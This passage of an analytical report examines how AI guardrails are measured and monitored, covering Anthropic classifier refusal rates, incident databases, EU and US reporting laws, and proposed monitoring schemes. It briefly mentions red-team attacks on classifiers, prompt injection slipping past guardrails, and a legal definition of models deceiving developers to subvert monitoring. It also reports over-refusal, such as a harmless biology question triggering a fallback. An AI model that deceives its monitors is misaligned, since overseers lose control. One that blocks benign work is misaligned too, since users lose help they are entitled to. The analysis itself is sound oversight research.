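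In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set two of Anthropic's closed guardrails to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat, another collection of real chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's production traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. The WildChat rate was the right order of magnitude but overestimated live refusals by factors of 1.4 and 2.6. Although the guardrails had the same refusal rate on WildChat, one refused nearly twice as much live traffic as the other.

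Recorded text is most useful when it resembles what a product's own users write. Tan and colleagues trained one version of their classifier only on comments from Singaporean forums and another only on public English datasets. The first averaged an F1 score of 80.3% and the second 45.3%.

### Refusal rates at Anthropic

Anthropic's classifiers are closed, but the company publishes more about their effect on live traffic than most makers of open classifiers do. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They ran it in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries.

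This figure is a flag rate, and Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many flags were correct. At most about 0.05% of harmless queries were wrongly flagged, since the system can't have wrongly flagged more queries than it flagged in total. Precision could be anything from 0% to 100%, and recall is unknown.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* nonetheless describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would make it an error rate. If half the flags were correct, the true rate on harmless queries would be 0.025%. The announcement also calls the result an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But a system of the earlier design refused only 0.073% of production traffic when Cunningham and colleagues tested it, and the drop from that rate is about 32%.

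Anthropic had people attack the system to look for misses. They found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. That is good evidence that the system is hard to defeat, but it doesn't measure the share of harmful live queries the system catches.

Anthropic's figures for its newer models are relative. Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with safeguards that sent almost all biology queries to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update cut these "fallbacks" by about 85% in the company's testing. Depending on the starting rate, that could mean a fall from 10% of queries to 1.5%, or from 1% to 0.15%. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later gave the 85% figure for a narrower group, harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

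In that announcement, Anthropic also promises about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, but elsewhere calls this 60% fewer false positives. Part of the reduction came from a new policy that lets Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities. Blocking such requests was correct under the old policy, so fewer blocks don't necessarily mean the classifier is more accurate. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports both percentages as reductions in interventions, which is the safer description.

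A low refusal rate can also mean that a system misses harmful requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 19 models on 15 biology prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. Seven refused only 9% to 73% of the time. Ranking those models by how seldom they refuse would place some of them higher because they failed to refuse harmful prompts.

Outsiders can find individual false positives in a closed system. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, though the question later worked normally. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in tests affected by its safeguards. Neither result estimates how often ordinary users encounter false positives.

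Even this kind of check depends on the maker showing when a safeguard intervenes. Some of Fable 5's safeguards were invisible to users at launch. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in June, Anthropic called that "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to tell users whenever one intervenes.

### Why poor results rarely appear

Nearly all the production figures above come from the companies that built or run the guardrails, and those companies chose which figures to release. Suppose ten companies measured false-block rates of 0.5%, 0.8%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 4%, 5%, 6%, 8% and 12%, and only those at 1% or below published. The average published rate would be about 0.8%, while the average for all ten would be 4.2%. Nobody knows how strong this effect is for real guardrails, because there is no record of the unpublished results. Guardrails that do badly in shadow mode may also never go live, which would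 leave them out of the results from full deployment.

Companies do publish unfavourable results, often once they have something better to announce. In 2025, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reported that the refusal rate on production traffic was "not statistically significantly higher" with the company's first system than without it. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues introduced that system's replacement and wrote that the first system's 0.38% refusal rate had limited its "deployment viability". Both statements can be true, but the first gave readers little reason to expect the second. The OneShield paper is a welcome exception, since it reports the self-harm detector's low precision without offering a fix.

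Companies also have legitimate reasons to withhold details. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) found that none of 18 sources on fraud and investigation reported a clear cost or delay per decision. Gabani suggests that public evidence is thin because publishing it can expose details that help adversaries. *SIRF* (2026), which describes an industrial system for controlling risky content, withholds traffic volumes, exact thresholds and confidence intervals "for compliance". It openly presents its production results as confirmation that the system works, not as a measurement of how well it works.

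It is reasonable to keep thresholds secret, since an attacker could use them. But an attacker would probably gain little from learning how many messages Uber's reviewers labelled, or whether Uber's 2% figure refers to all messages or only to those that needed blocking.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, judges that safeguards vary in how widely they are used and how well they have been proven in the real world. Its November 2025 update had already pointed to a lack of shared metrics. The published guardrail results also lack shared metrics. Uber reports false passes, IBM reports precision, FLAME's developers count sessions, and Anthropic reports refusals, so even if every figure is accurate, a company choosing a guardrail can't use them to tell which one works best.

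## What do incident reports say about guardrails that failed?

Incident reports mostly describe the harm and the AI system involved, and leave out the guardrails that were supposed to prevent it. If they covered guardrails, they could supply some of the missing evidence, because companies have less control over what becomes public after something goes wrong than over which production results they publish.

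### Four failures behind one news story

Suppose the chatbot of Tansley, the invented furniture retailer, tells a customer to remove a stain by mixing two cleaning products. The mixture gives off a poisonous gas, and a local newspaper reports that the customer went to hospital. At least four different failures could explain the incident.

| Failure | What Tansley's logs and code would show | Likely repair |
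|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | No classifier anywhere in the product | Add one |
| Guardrail off | A classifier in the code, but no check of this reply | Turn it on, or extend it to this channel |
| Wrong verdict | A check that returned "safe" | Change the classifier, policy or threshold |
| Right verdict ignored | A check that returned "unsafe", and a reply that went out anyway | Let the verdict block replies, or change how staff handle flags |

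The newspaper's readers can't tell which of the four happened. They would need to know the guardrail's name and version, whether it was on for this message, what it returned, what threshold applied, and whether a person overrode it.

Knowing the threshold helps readers tell whether a failure came from a weakness in the classifier or a choice by the company. If PolicyLM gave the cleaning advice a score of 0.50, it would flag the advice at its standard threshold of 0.46 but let it through at its higher threshold of 0.59. A report that blamed PolicyLM for letting the advice through at the higher threshold would lead other customers to look for a new classifier when they only needed to check a setting.

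The policy matters for the same reason. If Tansley's policy left out dangerous household advice, the policy was at fault, and a more accurate classifier would also have returned "safe".

Saying that a guardrail was on can be misleading, because it gives no protection if its classifier is down and the product lets messages through unchecked. Cloudflare's gateway handles classifier outages this way for customers who only flag messages.

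### The fields in incident databases

The best-known public collection of reports of harm from AI systems is the AI Incident Database. Its editors and outside researchers label each incident. The database's *List of taxonomies* includes a set of labels from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, which classifies harms for policymakers. Another set, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, covers technical causes.

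The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* adds labels to the same incidents, such as the severity of harm in ten categories. The OECD has its own incident monitor, and its *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 reporting criteria for governments.

| Record | What it covers | Where guardrail details could go |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Basis of the harm, sector, and the system's known goal, technology and technical failure | A classifier under technology; a wrong verdict under technical failure |
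| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Type and cause of risk, intent, timing, severity, the system's purpose, alleged entities, confidence | The guardrail's maker as an alleged entity |
| OECD common reporting framework | Context, high-risk systems, current and emerging risks, and effects on people and the planet | The abstract mentions no criterion for safeguards |
| OECD incident monitor | Incidents and hazards worldwide, under shared definitions | The overview mentions no field for safeguards |

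The first two databases have no listed field specifically for a guardrail's version, its threshold, whether it was on, or whether a person overrode it. An editor could put these details in a written description, but a researcher couldn't reliably filter or count them.

The technical-failure labels come closest to what a researcher would need. In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor describe how experts can infer the likely causes of an incident from public information. ("Open source" here refers to publicly known incidents, not to open software.) They acknowledge that outsiders seldom know the exact cause. Because news reports often lack technical detail, the AI Incident Database marks each cause as "known" or "potential".

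That distinction is useful, but it also means that a count of causes would prove little. In the Tansley case, an expert who read only the newspaper could reasonably list "no guardrail" and "wrong verdict" as potential causes. If experts did this for 100 incidents, the totals would show which causes they find plausible rather than how often guardrails were missing.

*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) also concludes that existing databases lack detail and a standard structure. Searching their text for "Llama Guard" would find only reports whose authors knew the name and chose to include it. Finding none wouldn't mean that Llama Guard had never failed, since a journalist covering the Tansley story would have no obvious way to learn which classifier the retailer used.

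### "What is protein?"

A guardrail failure is easier to diagnose when the guardrail's action is visible, as it was when this question triggered Claude Fable 5's switch to a weaker model. Nobody was hurt, so the case would be unlikely to qualify for an incident database. It is still a documented case of a filter doing something its users would not want, although the filter was closed-source.

The switch means that there was a guardrail, it was on, and the product acted on its verdict. That rules out three of the four failures and leaves a wrong verdict, which seems obvious for such a harmless question.

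But the verdict may have been correct under the policy at the time, because Fable 5's safeguards applied to almost all biology queries at launch. The classifier made an error if its task was to recognise dangerous biology, but if it was meant to recognise any biology, it worked correctly and the policy was too broad. The user sees the same switch in both cases and can't see the classifier's score or threshold.

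The question later worked normally. Anthropic may have retrained the classifier, raised the threshold or narrowed the policy. The question might also have scored close to the threshold, so the classifier gave a different result the second time. The public record therefore shows an unwanted intervention but not its cause.

A missed harmful message usually leaves even less evidence. When a chatbot gives dangerous advice, the user sees a reply that looks the same whether a classifier approved it or never checked it. Outsiders can tell that no guardrail stopped the reply, but to identify which of the four failures occurred, they need the company's logs or a statement from someone who has read them.

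### What the law requires companies to report

Regulators can demand information that journalists can't get. Three laws, one in the EU and two in US states, now include duties to report serious AI incidents, but they cover few of the products that use open-source guardrails.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers are mainly the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. *How to report serious AI incidents*, a summary by the law firm OlarteMoure, defines serious incidents as death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. AI counts as high-risk if it is used in one of eight areas or as a safety component in certain regulated products. A furniture retailer's customer-service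 chatbot would probably fall outside both groups, even if its advice put someone in hospital.

An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 did not change the reporting duty in Article 73 but postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, those rules now apply from December 2, 2027 for the eight areas of use and from August 2, 2028 for regulated products. They include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty probably has little practical effect until then. Systems already on the market by those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2, 2030.

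The amendments also changed who receives some of the reports. The final text (Council of the EU, 2026) makes the European Commission's AI Office solely responsible for many systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Providers of high-risk systems in this group report serious incidents to the AI Office, which passes the information to the national authority.

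It isn't yet clear how much these reports will contain about safeguards. The European Commission opened a consultation on a standard form in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), and I found no final version. The draft form has five sections. The first covers administrative information, and the second covers data about the system, where a provider could describe its guardrail. The Commission also aims to follow the OECD's framework wherever possible (European Commission, 2025), so any gap in that framework could carry over into EU reports.

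Article 55 separately requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. A corrective measure could be a new or stricter guardrail, so these reports might reveal that an earlier one had failed. But the duty doesn't extend to a company that adds Llama Guard to someone else's model. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

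**California's SB 53**, signed on September 29, 2025, applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Open-source guardrails are far below that level. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text, so a classifier with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need

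6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations

or less than 1% of the threshold.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Three of the four kinds involve death, injury or the harm from a "catastrophic risk", such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The fourth kind, which is closest to a guardrail failure, covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke this behavior. It could include a model that tricked a safety classifier, but not a user who did so.

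Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's form requires the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Developers could mention a guardrail in the description, but the law doesn't require them to. It does require large developers to publish how they apply safeguards and how they use outsiders to assess them, so the state may know what a company planned without learning whether the safeguard worked during an incident.

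New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same definitions and the same four items as California's law. The main difference is its 72-hour deadline, which starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe one has. The governor signed the original act on December 19, 2025, and lawmakers replaced much of its text in 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary, gives a start date of January 1, 2027. I found no 2026 amendment to California's law.

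| Rule | Who must report | Start | Required details about a guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | High-risk rules apply from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | Form still in draft |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models | Already applies | Possible corrective measures, which may include one |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Already applies | None |
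| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | January 1, 2027 | None |

The public will see little of what developers file in California or New York. Cal OES, the California office that receives the reports, describes a confidential portal on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and both states exempt the reports from public-records requests. Each state will publish anonymised totals once a year, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also bars New York's publications from including anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

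Developers may write more frankly in a confidential report because attackers and competitors can't read it. But this benefit is small if the reporting form has no question about the guardrail.

### Records that name the product and version

Software security has a much older reporting system. A public vulnerability record typically gives the program's name, the affected versions and any version that fixes the flaw. These records cover guardrail toolkits like other software, and they are the only public source that normally gives the name and version.

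Security records for guardrail toolkits cover two kinds of problem. One is a mistake in the toolkit's own code, or in a package it depends on, that could let an attacker crash the program, read private data or run commands. The other is a compromised package, in which an attacker publishes a malicious release under the toolkit's real name, as happened with version 0.10.1 of Guardrails AI's toolkit in May 2026. Anyone who keeps a list of installed packages can check it against the record and know within minutes whether they had that version.

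The same record contains almost no information about how well the guardrail judged messages. The maintainers' advice to replace passwords and access keys suggests that the main danger was stolen credentials. A compromised toolkit could still block harmful messages correctly while copying a company's keys, and one that approves every harmful message could have no known vulnerabilities. Vulnerability records usually describe a fifth problem, separate from the four failures, in which the guardrail endangers the system around it.

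Wrong verdicts also fit poorly into this system. A software flaw normally has a fix and a version number that marks it, but a classifier that misses some harmful prompts has no single flaw to fix. Every classifier misses some, and a company can change the error rate by moving the threshold. *A taxonomy for reporting and describing AI security incidents* (2024) notes that weaknesses in AI models are often well known but that it is unclear whether anyone has exploited them in practice, so a useful report needs more context than a conventional one. For example, Young found that Qwen3Guard caught only about a third of newly written harmful prompts, but there is no matching record of harm.

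Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers in the EU have also had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The rule covers "products with digital elements", which would probably include commercial software that contains a guardrail toolkit. These reports could show that attackers exploited a toolkit, but a misclassified message alone would probably not count as a security vulnerability.

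### Why incident counts can't give failure rates

Even if every incident report named the guardrail and its verdict, it would be wrong to rank guardrails by their number of incidents. The table illustrates this with two invented classifiers, assuming that one miss in 10,000 leads to a public report.

| | Classifier X | Classifier Y |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages in a year | 2,000,000 | 20,000 |
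| Share missed | 5% | 50% |
| Messages missed | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful messages caught | 1,900,000 | 10,000 |
| Public incident reports | 10 | 1 |

Classifier Y misses harmful messages ten times as often as classifier X but has a tenth as many reports, because far fewer people use it. To correct for this, a researcher would need to know how many harmful messages each classifier received. Download counts and telemetry don't provide that number, and incident databases don't record the 1.9 million messages that X caught, because those messages didn't lead to incidents.

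The chance that a miss becomes public also varies. If X protected a famous chatbot and journalists reported its misses five times as often, it would have 50 reports instead of 10 with no change in its performance. A miss by an internal company tool might never reach the press. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, reporting to the AI Incident Database is voluntary, so the data have some sampling bias. The repository also uses a language model to label the incidents, which adds errors.

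Trends over time have the same problem. If use of X doubled and its error rate stayed the same, reports of its failures would double too. A new legal duty to report could raise the count even if guardrails were improving.

Adding the databases together wouldn't help either, because MIT's tracker labels incidents from the AI Incident Database. An incident in both is still one incident, and agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation.

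The mix of incidents is another reason for caution. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's breakdown, the most common purpose of the systems involved is generating deepfake videos. Most classifiers in this field check text or still images, so many of these incidents would provide no evidence about them. In the same breakdown, 35% of incidents fall in the EU's high-risk category. If that classification is roughly right, most incidents like those already in the database would fall outside Article 73 even after the high-risk rules take effect.

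Individual reports can still help people who run guardrails. One well-documented miss disproves a claim that a classifier never misses a certain kind of message, and a developer can add that message to a test set. If Tansley's records showed that its classifier had approved the cleaning advice, other retailers with the same version could immediately test their own copies on the same reply.

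## What monitoring of safety tools has been proposed?

Incident reports cover only harms that somebody noticed. Routine monitoring would also cover periods when nothing obvious went wrong and supply the totals that incident counts lack. Since 2024, researchers and government agencies have proposed several ways to monitor AI systems after release. Most proposals concern large general-purpose models, and only some mention the safeguards around them.

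### Linking use to harm

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that governments should collect and link three kinds of evidence. The last column of the table extends their scheme to guardrails and is not part of their proposal.

| Kind of evidence | Usual source | What governments could request | Equivalent for a guardrail |
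|---|---|---|---|
| Model integration and usage | Model hosts | Total volume, use by sector and region, downtime | Which products call a classifier, and how often |
| Application usage | Application developers | Purpose of requests, use of tools, anonymised chats | Coverage, settings and flag rate |
| Incidents and impact | Outside observation, in most cases | Declined requests, closed accounts, reported harm | Harmful replies that reached users |

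An example shows the benefit of linking them. Suppose that chatbots at ten hospitals give dangerous advice about doses in the same month, and that eight of the ten run the same version of a classifier. If 80% of all hospital chatbots run that version, eight is the expected number. If only 20% do, chance alone would produce eight or more about once in 13,000 times, so investigators should look at the classifier first. Incident reports can show how many of the ten chatbots ran that version, but the percentage for all hospital chatbots has to come from hosts or application developers. The chatbots' own logs would then show whether the classifier was on and what it returned.

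Much of the proposal borrows from other industries. The UK's Office for National Statistics receives anonymised data from payment firms, and a 2017 law lets it compel businesses to answer surveys. The UK's financial regulator tracks how often payment services are available, and a record of guardrail outages would be similar. The US Food and Drug Administration monitors the effects of drugs after they go on sale and can add a warning label or withdraw a drug. Stein and colleagues call such monitoring "at least partly effective", and their examples show mixed results. Accident investigations sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries, and industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality.

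Stein and colleagues suggest requesting nine data points, and they mention safeguards in describing three of them. One is anonymised chat logs, which researchers could search for safeguard failures if users consented. Another is incident reports, which could inform new laws or safeguards. The third is misuse statistics, such as the number of declined requests, which they list as a measure of "safeguard efficacy". That description is too generous because a count of refusals, like a flag rate, doesn't show how many were correct. Stein and colleagues also warn that companies required to report misuse may start detecting less of it. Requesting sampled recall as well would weaken that incentive, because a company that stopped looking for misuse would have to report low recall.

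*Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), an earlier version of the proposal, lists the monitoring of guardrails under application usage. But its example of a guardrail is a product's terms of use, so here too the term does not refer to software that checks messages.

This scheme is hardest to apply to open-weight models. Stein and colleagues note that developers could, in theory, run these models on their own hardware, and that governments would then struggle to collect usage data from so many small hosts. This is a practical concern for guardrails, because the classifiers are small enough for many companies to run themselves.

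### Partnership on AI's recommendations

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that develops guidance with companies, researchers and civil society groups, held working groups and a workshop for Pratt and Tanjaya's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*. It then reviewed what model makers document after release. Pratt and Tanjaya recommend that companies share usage information, support research on societal effects, report incidents and policy violations, and share user feedback. They found little evidence that anyone tracks and shares how open models are used. Makers of closed models commonly monitor for abuse but seldom publish even a summary of what they find.

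They blame this partly on "finger-pointing". Without agreed responsibilities, a model's maker can blame the application developer, who can blame the host. A guardrail adds at least one more company to that chain.

They recommended that governments commit to investing in monitoring by September 2025, draw up blueprints for incident monitoring by March 2026, and extend the monitoring structures by March 2027 to cover the usage of models above an agreed level of risk or capability. A safety classifier would almost certainly fall below any such level, even if thousands of products depended on it.

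The recommendation most relevant to guardrails, which has no date, is that makers of open models research how to collect usage information and work out with application developers and hosting firms who can realistically monitor incidents. Pratt and Tanjaya mention safeguards mainly as something model makers already describe in pre-release documents. To cover guardrails, the practices would need an entry for how the safeguard performed after release.

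### What governments have done so far

NIST's *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed official study among the documents discussed here. For the study, NIST held three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. At least three apply to guardrails: whether a system still works as intended, whether its service is consistent, and whether it resists attacks and misuse.

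The study mainly lists unsolved problems. Participants complained that there were no standards to monitor against, and one asked of commercial monitoring tools, "Has anyone assessed them?" The study does not cover measuring adoption, so its scope would include a guardrail's outages and errors but not the number of products that run it.

Later NIST work focuses on incidents. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November NIST bulletin, lists evidence collection and information sharing among the areas for future work. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, which NIST has started using in place of "AI".) *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, contains ten voluntary practices, including one on validating the monitors that watch AI agents. It also defines a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably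 have led to an incident and may expose a weakness in the controls. A record of near-misses would be valuable for guardrails, because most messages that guardrails miss cause no visible harm.

The definition covers only agents that act without instruction, and the agencies count anything an agent does because of an attacker's prompt injection as instructed. The definition would therefore exclude cases where a guardrail failed to stop a prompt injection.

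*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires monitoring after release. Article 72 of the EU AI Act also requires it for high-risk systems, and Article 73 requires incident reporting, but both articles will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

| Proposal or guidance | What it includes about safeguards | What guardrails would need | Status |
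|---|---|---|---|
| Stein and colleagues | Declined requests, safeguard failures in chat logs, incident reports that inform safeguards | Name, version, coverage, sampled errors | Proposal |
| Pratt and Tanjaya | Policy violations and the response to them | Performance after release | Recommendations, some past their dates |
| Rao and colleagues | Security monitoring; classifiers as one part of a system | Agreed measures, and adoption | Published study |
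| NIST, NSA and CISA | Validation of monitors for AI agents | Ordinary chatbots, and failures caused by users | Voluntary practices |

None of the documents in the table requires a company to report which guardrail it runs or how often that guardrail is wrong. The table leaves out the UK AI Security Institute and Singapore's government, whose guidance may go further. Four instruments could fill parts of this reporting gap.

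### A component list

Software companies already keep lists of the packages in their products, known as software bills of materials, so that they can find out quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. A list that covered guardrails would work as follows:

1. Whenever the company builds a new release, its build system records each guardrail toolkit and classifier, with the exact version.
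2. For each classifier, it also records a hash, a short code calculated from the weights file. A renamed copy has the same hash as the original, and a compressed copy has a different one.
3. An engineer adds the guardrails that the build system can't see, such as one that the company has turned on in a cloud gateway.
4. The company keeps every dated list, and shares the current one with customers or a regulator.

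Two common formats for listing software components, SPDX and CycloneDX, can already describe AI models. SPDX has had AI fields since version 3.0, including fields for a model's type, its limitations and the decision threshold behind a reported metric. CycloneDX has had an entry type for machine-learning models since version 1.5 and can attach performance figures with confidence intervals. These fields describe the model itself, so a company would have to add its own entries for whether the guardrail can block messages and which traffic it checks.

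*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a draft NIST guide to AI and cybersecurity. According to a law firm's summary, *Cyber AI Profiles* (Farmer and Abutouq), the draft recommends that organisations keep inventories of their models, agents and embedded AI integrations. Guardrails would fit into these categories.

A component list shows that a tool has been integrated, which is the second step of adoption, but not that it has reached any later step. For example, Tansley's list would have included Qwen3Guard during the two years when the setting was off.

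The usual objection to such a list, as to any public naming of a guardrail, is that it helps attackers. A company can reduce this risk by giving the list to customers and regulators without posting it online, and by leaving out thresholds and known failures. These precautions are less convincing when a product still runs a release with a published weakness, because the exact version number is then the most useful thing an attacker could learn, and a list sent to hundreds of customers will probably leak. Such a company should update before it shares the list, but the companies that most need to update may be the slowest to do so.

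### Confidential reports to a regulator

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registers of the most capable models. Developers would register a model before release, confirm or update the entry twice a year, and summarise how they monitor the model in use. The register would stay confidential, so companies could include figures that they wouldn't publish, and a regulator could learn more than customers do. Companies that failed to comply would pay a fine based on their turnover.

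This design excludes guardrails, because McKernon and colleagues set the threshold for registration above the capabilities of the general-purpose models of 2024. A register of products would suit guardrails better. The closest example McKernon and colleagues give is the US database of medical devices, in which each device has an identifier linked to its model and version.

A version for guardrails might run like this:

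1. The regulator gives each eligible product a number.
2. Twice a year, the operator reports the guardrail's name and version, its coverage and outages, and any error rates that it has measured.
3. Inspectors compare a random selection of reports with the operators' logs.
4. When an incident occurs, the operator files it under the same product number.
5. The regulator publishes totals that don't identify companies.

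The fourth step follows Carnegie Mellon University's slides *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), which recommend linking government registers of AI systems to incident reports. Existing state laws provide a confidential channel for reporting serious incidents, but they lack the routine reports needed to calculate a failure rate. With both kinds of report, a regulator could see, for example, that 6 of the 40 products using one version had an incident, compared with 2 of 200 using another. It could also warn all 40 operators on the day someone found a flaw in the first version.

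Stein and colleagues point out that commercial interests can conflict with public safety where governments have offered companies full confidentiality. A regulator that relied on companies to volunteer data might hesitate to publish an embarrassing total. Committing in advance to which totals it will publish and when would help, although customers still couldn't look up figures for the product they use.

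Deciding who would file the report is harder for open-source tools than for commercial ones. A volunteer who maintains a guardrail toolkit can't make its users report anything, and usually doesn't know who they are. The sensible answer is to require the company that operates the product to report, and to ask maintainers only for a function that exports the necessary counts in a standard format. This is not enough when the regulator has no authority over the operator, or when the operator has changed the guardrail so much that the export no longer works. Pratt and Tanjaya don't settle what counts as a substantial change to a model, or what a company must document after making such a change.

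### Telemetry with added noise

Some questions don't require a report from a named company. If a maintainer only wants to know what share of installations can block messages, the software can add randomness to each answer, so that the total is informative but no single answer is. Under the simplest method, called randomised response, each participating installation does the following:

1. It tosses a virtual coin. If the coin lands heads, it gives the true answer.
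2. If the coin lands tails, it tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth.
3. It stores that answer and sends it.

On average, half the answers are true and a quarter are random yeses, so the maintainer can work backwards:

share that can block = 2 × (share of yeses − 0.25)

If 400 of 1,000 installations report "yes", the estimate is 2 × (0.40 − 0.25), or 30%. The 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points, roughly twice what it would be without the noise. With only 100 installations, it would be 19 points, so the method is better suited to popular toolkits.

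A single "yes" is weak evidence that an installation can block, because one that can't will still send "yes" a quarter of the time. This protection would be lost if the installation randomized its answer again for each message. NeMo Guardrails sends usage messages every ten minutes, or 144 a day. Anyone who could link a day's messages would see about 75% yeses from an installation that can block and about 25% from one that can't. The software therefore has to store its first answer and repeat it.

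Totals require a different method, in which each product sends its weekly number of checks, up to a cap of, say, one million, and the collector adds random noise of about that size to the sum before publishing it. Noise of one million would change a total of 200 million checks from 2,000 products by only 0.5%, but it would make a total of one million checks from ten small products useless. The cap also undercounts the busiest products, and the method requires trusting the collector, who sees the exact numbers before adding the noise.

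Such telemetry could show how many checks participating installations run, which versions they use and how many of them block. Like existing telemetry, it would miss companies that don't take part and couldn't show whether the flags were right.

### A shared panel of operators

To measure errors, people have to label messages, and operators who label them differently can't compare their results. One participant in NIST's workshops complained that different ways of calculating metrics in each use case prevented the team from building common monitoring tools. A panel would address this by having several companies follow the same procedure:

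1. The members agree on a written policy and a labelling guide, with examples of borderline cases.
2. Labellers at every company judge the same few hundred invented messages. If one team marks 60 of 200 as harmful and another marks 90, the members revise the guide and try again.
3. Each company draws random samples of flagged and unflagged messages from its own traffic, and its own staff label them.
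4. It sends the counts to a coordinator, together with the guardrail's version and settings.
5. The coordinator publishes results for the panel as a whole.

The second step is the important one. Without it, a difference in recall between two products might come entirely from the labellers.

Pooling also makes rare misses easier to count. In the earlier example of a chatbot with a million messages a day, a sample of 10,000 unflagged messages contained about one miss, so recall could be from 62% to almost 100%. If ten operators with similar traffic each labelled 10,000 unflagged messages, they would find about ten misses in total and could estimate average recall at between 83% and 95%. That average might not apply to any one operator, because a guardrail could catch nearly everything at nine companies and almost nothing at the tenth.

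A panel can operate before anything goes wrong. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from its May workshop, distinguishes the continuous exchange of safety knowledge from formal notices to a government body. A panel is a form of continuous exchange, so companies could start one without a new law. However, the companies that volunteer would probably be those with results they don't mind sharing.

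Users may object to this monitoring because the sampled messages can include medical details or accounts of abuse. The panel's best safeguard is that no message leaves the company that received it. Members exchange only counts, and each can remove names before its staff read anything. Some risk remains, because a stranger still reads a private conversation, and a small count can identify someone if, for example, a clinic reports one harmful message on one day. Rao and colleagues cite a similar concern about AI agents, that the timestamps and details in an incident report could help an outsider identify the user. Publishing quarterly totals and leaving out very small groups would help, but would delay warnings.

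Better technology may further reduce the need to share messages with auditors. NIST's *Announcement* describes a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for computing on data held by different organisations. NIST and OpenMined plan to study how to evaluate AI systems when the data, models or test sets must stay confidential. If the resulting methods work for message samples, an outside auditor could check a company's figures without receiving its messages.

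### An example report

Stein and Dunlop included a mock-up of a report on an AI product. The mock-up below is for a guardrail instead. Marlow Bank, its chatbot and the Lockgate classifier are invented.

| Item | Marlow Assistant, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Product | Customer chatbot, on the bank's website and in its phone app |
| Guardrail | Lockgate 2.1, original weights, on the bank's own servers |
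| Settings | Checks customers' messages and blocks those scoring 0.50 or above |
| Policy | Version 4, in force since June 2026 |
| Messages received | 2,000,000 |
| Coverage | 80% (1,600,000 website messages; the app is not connected) |
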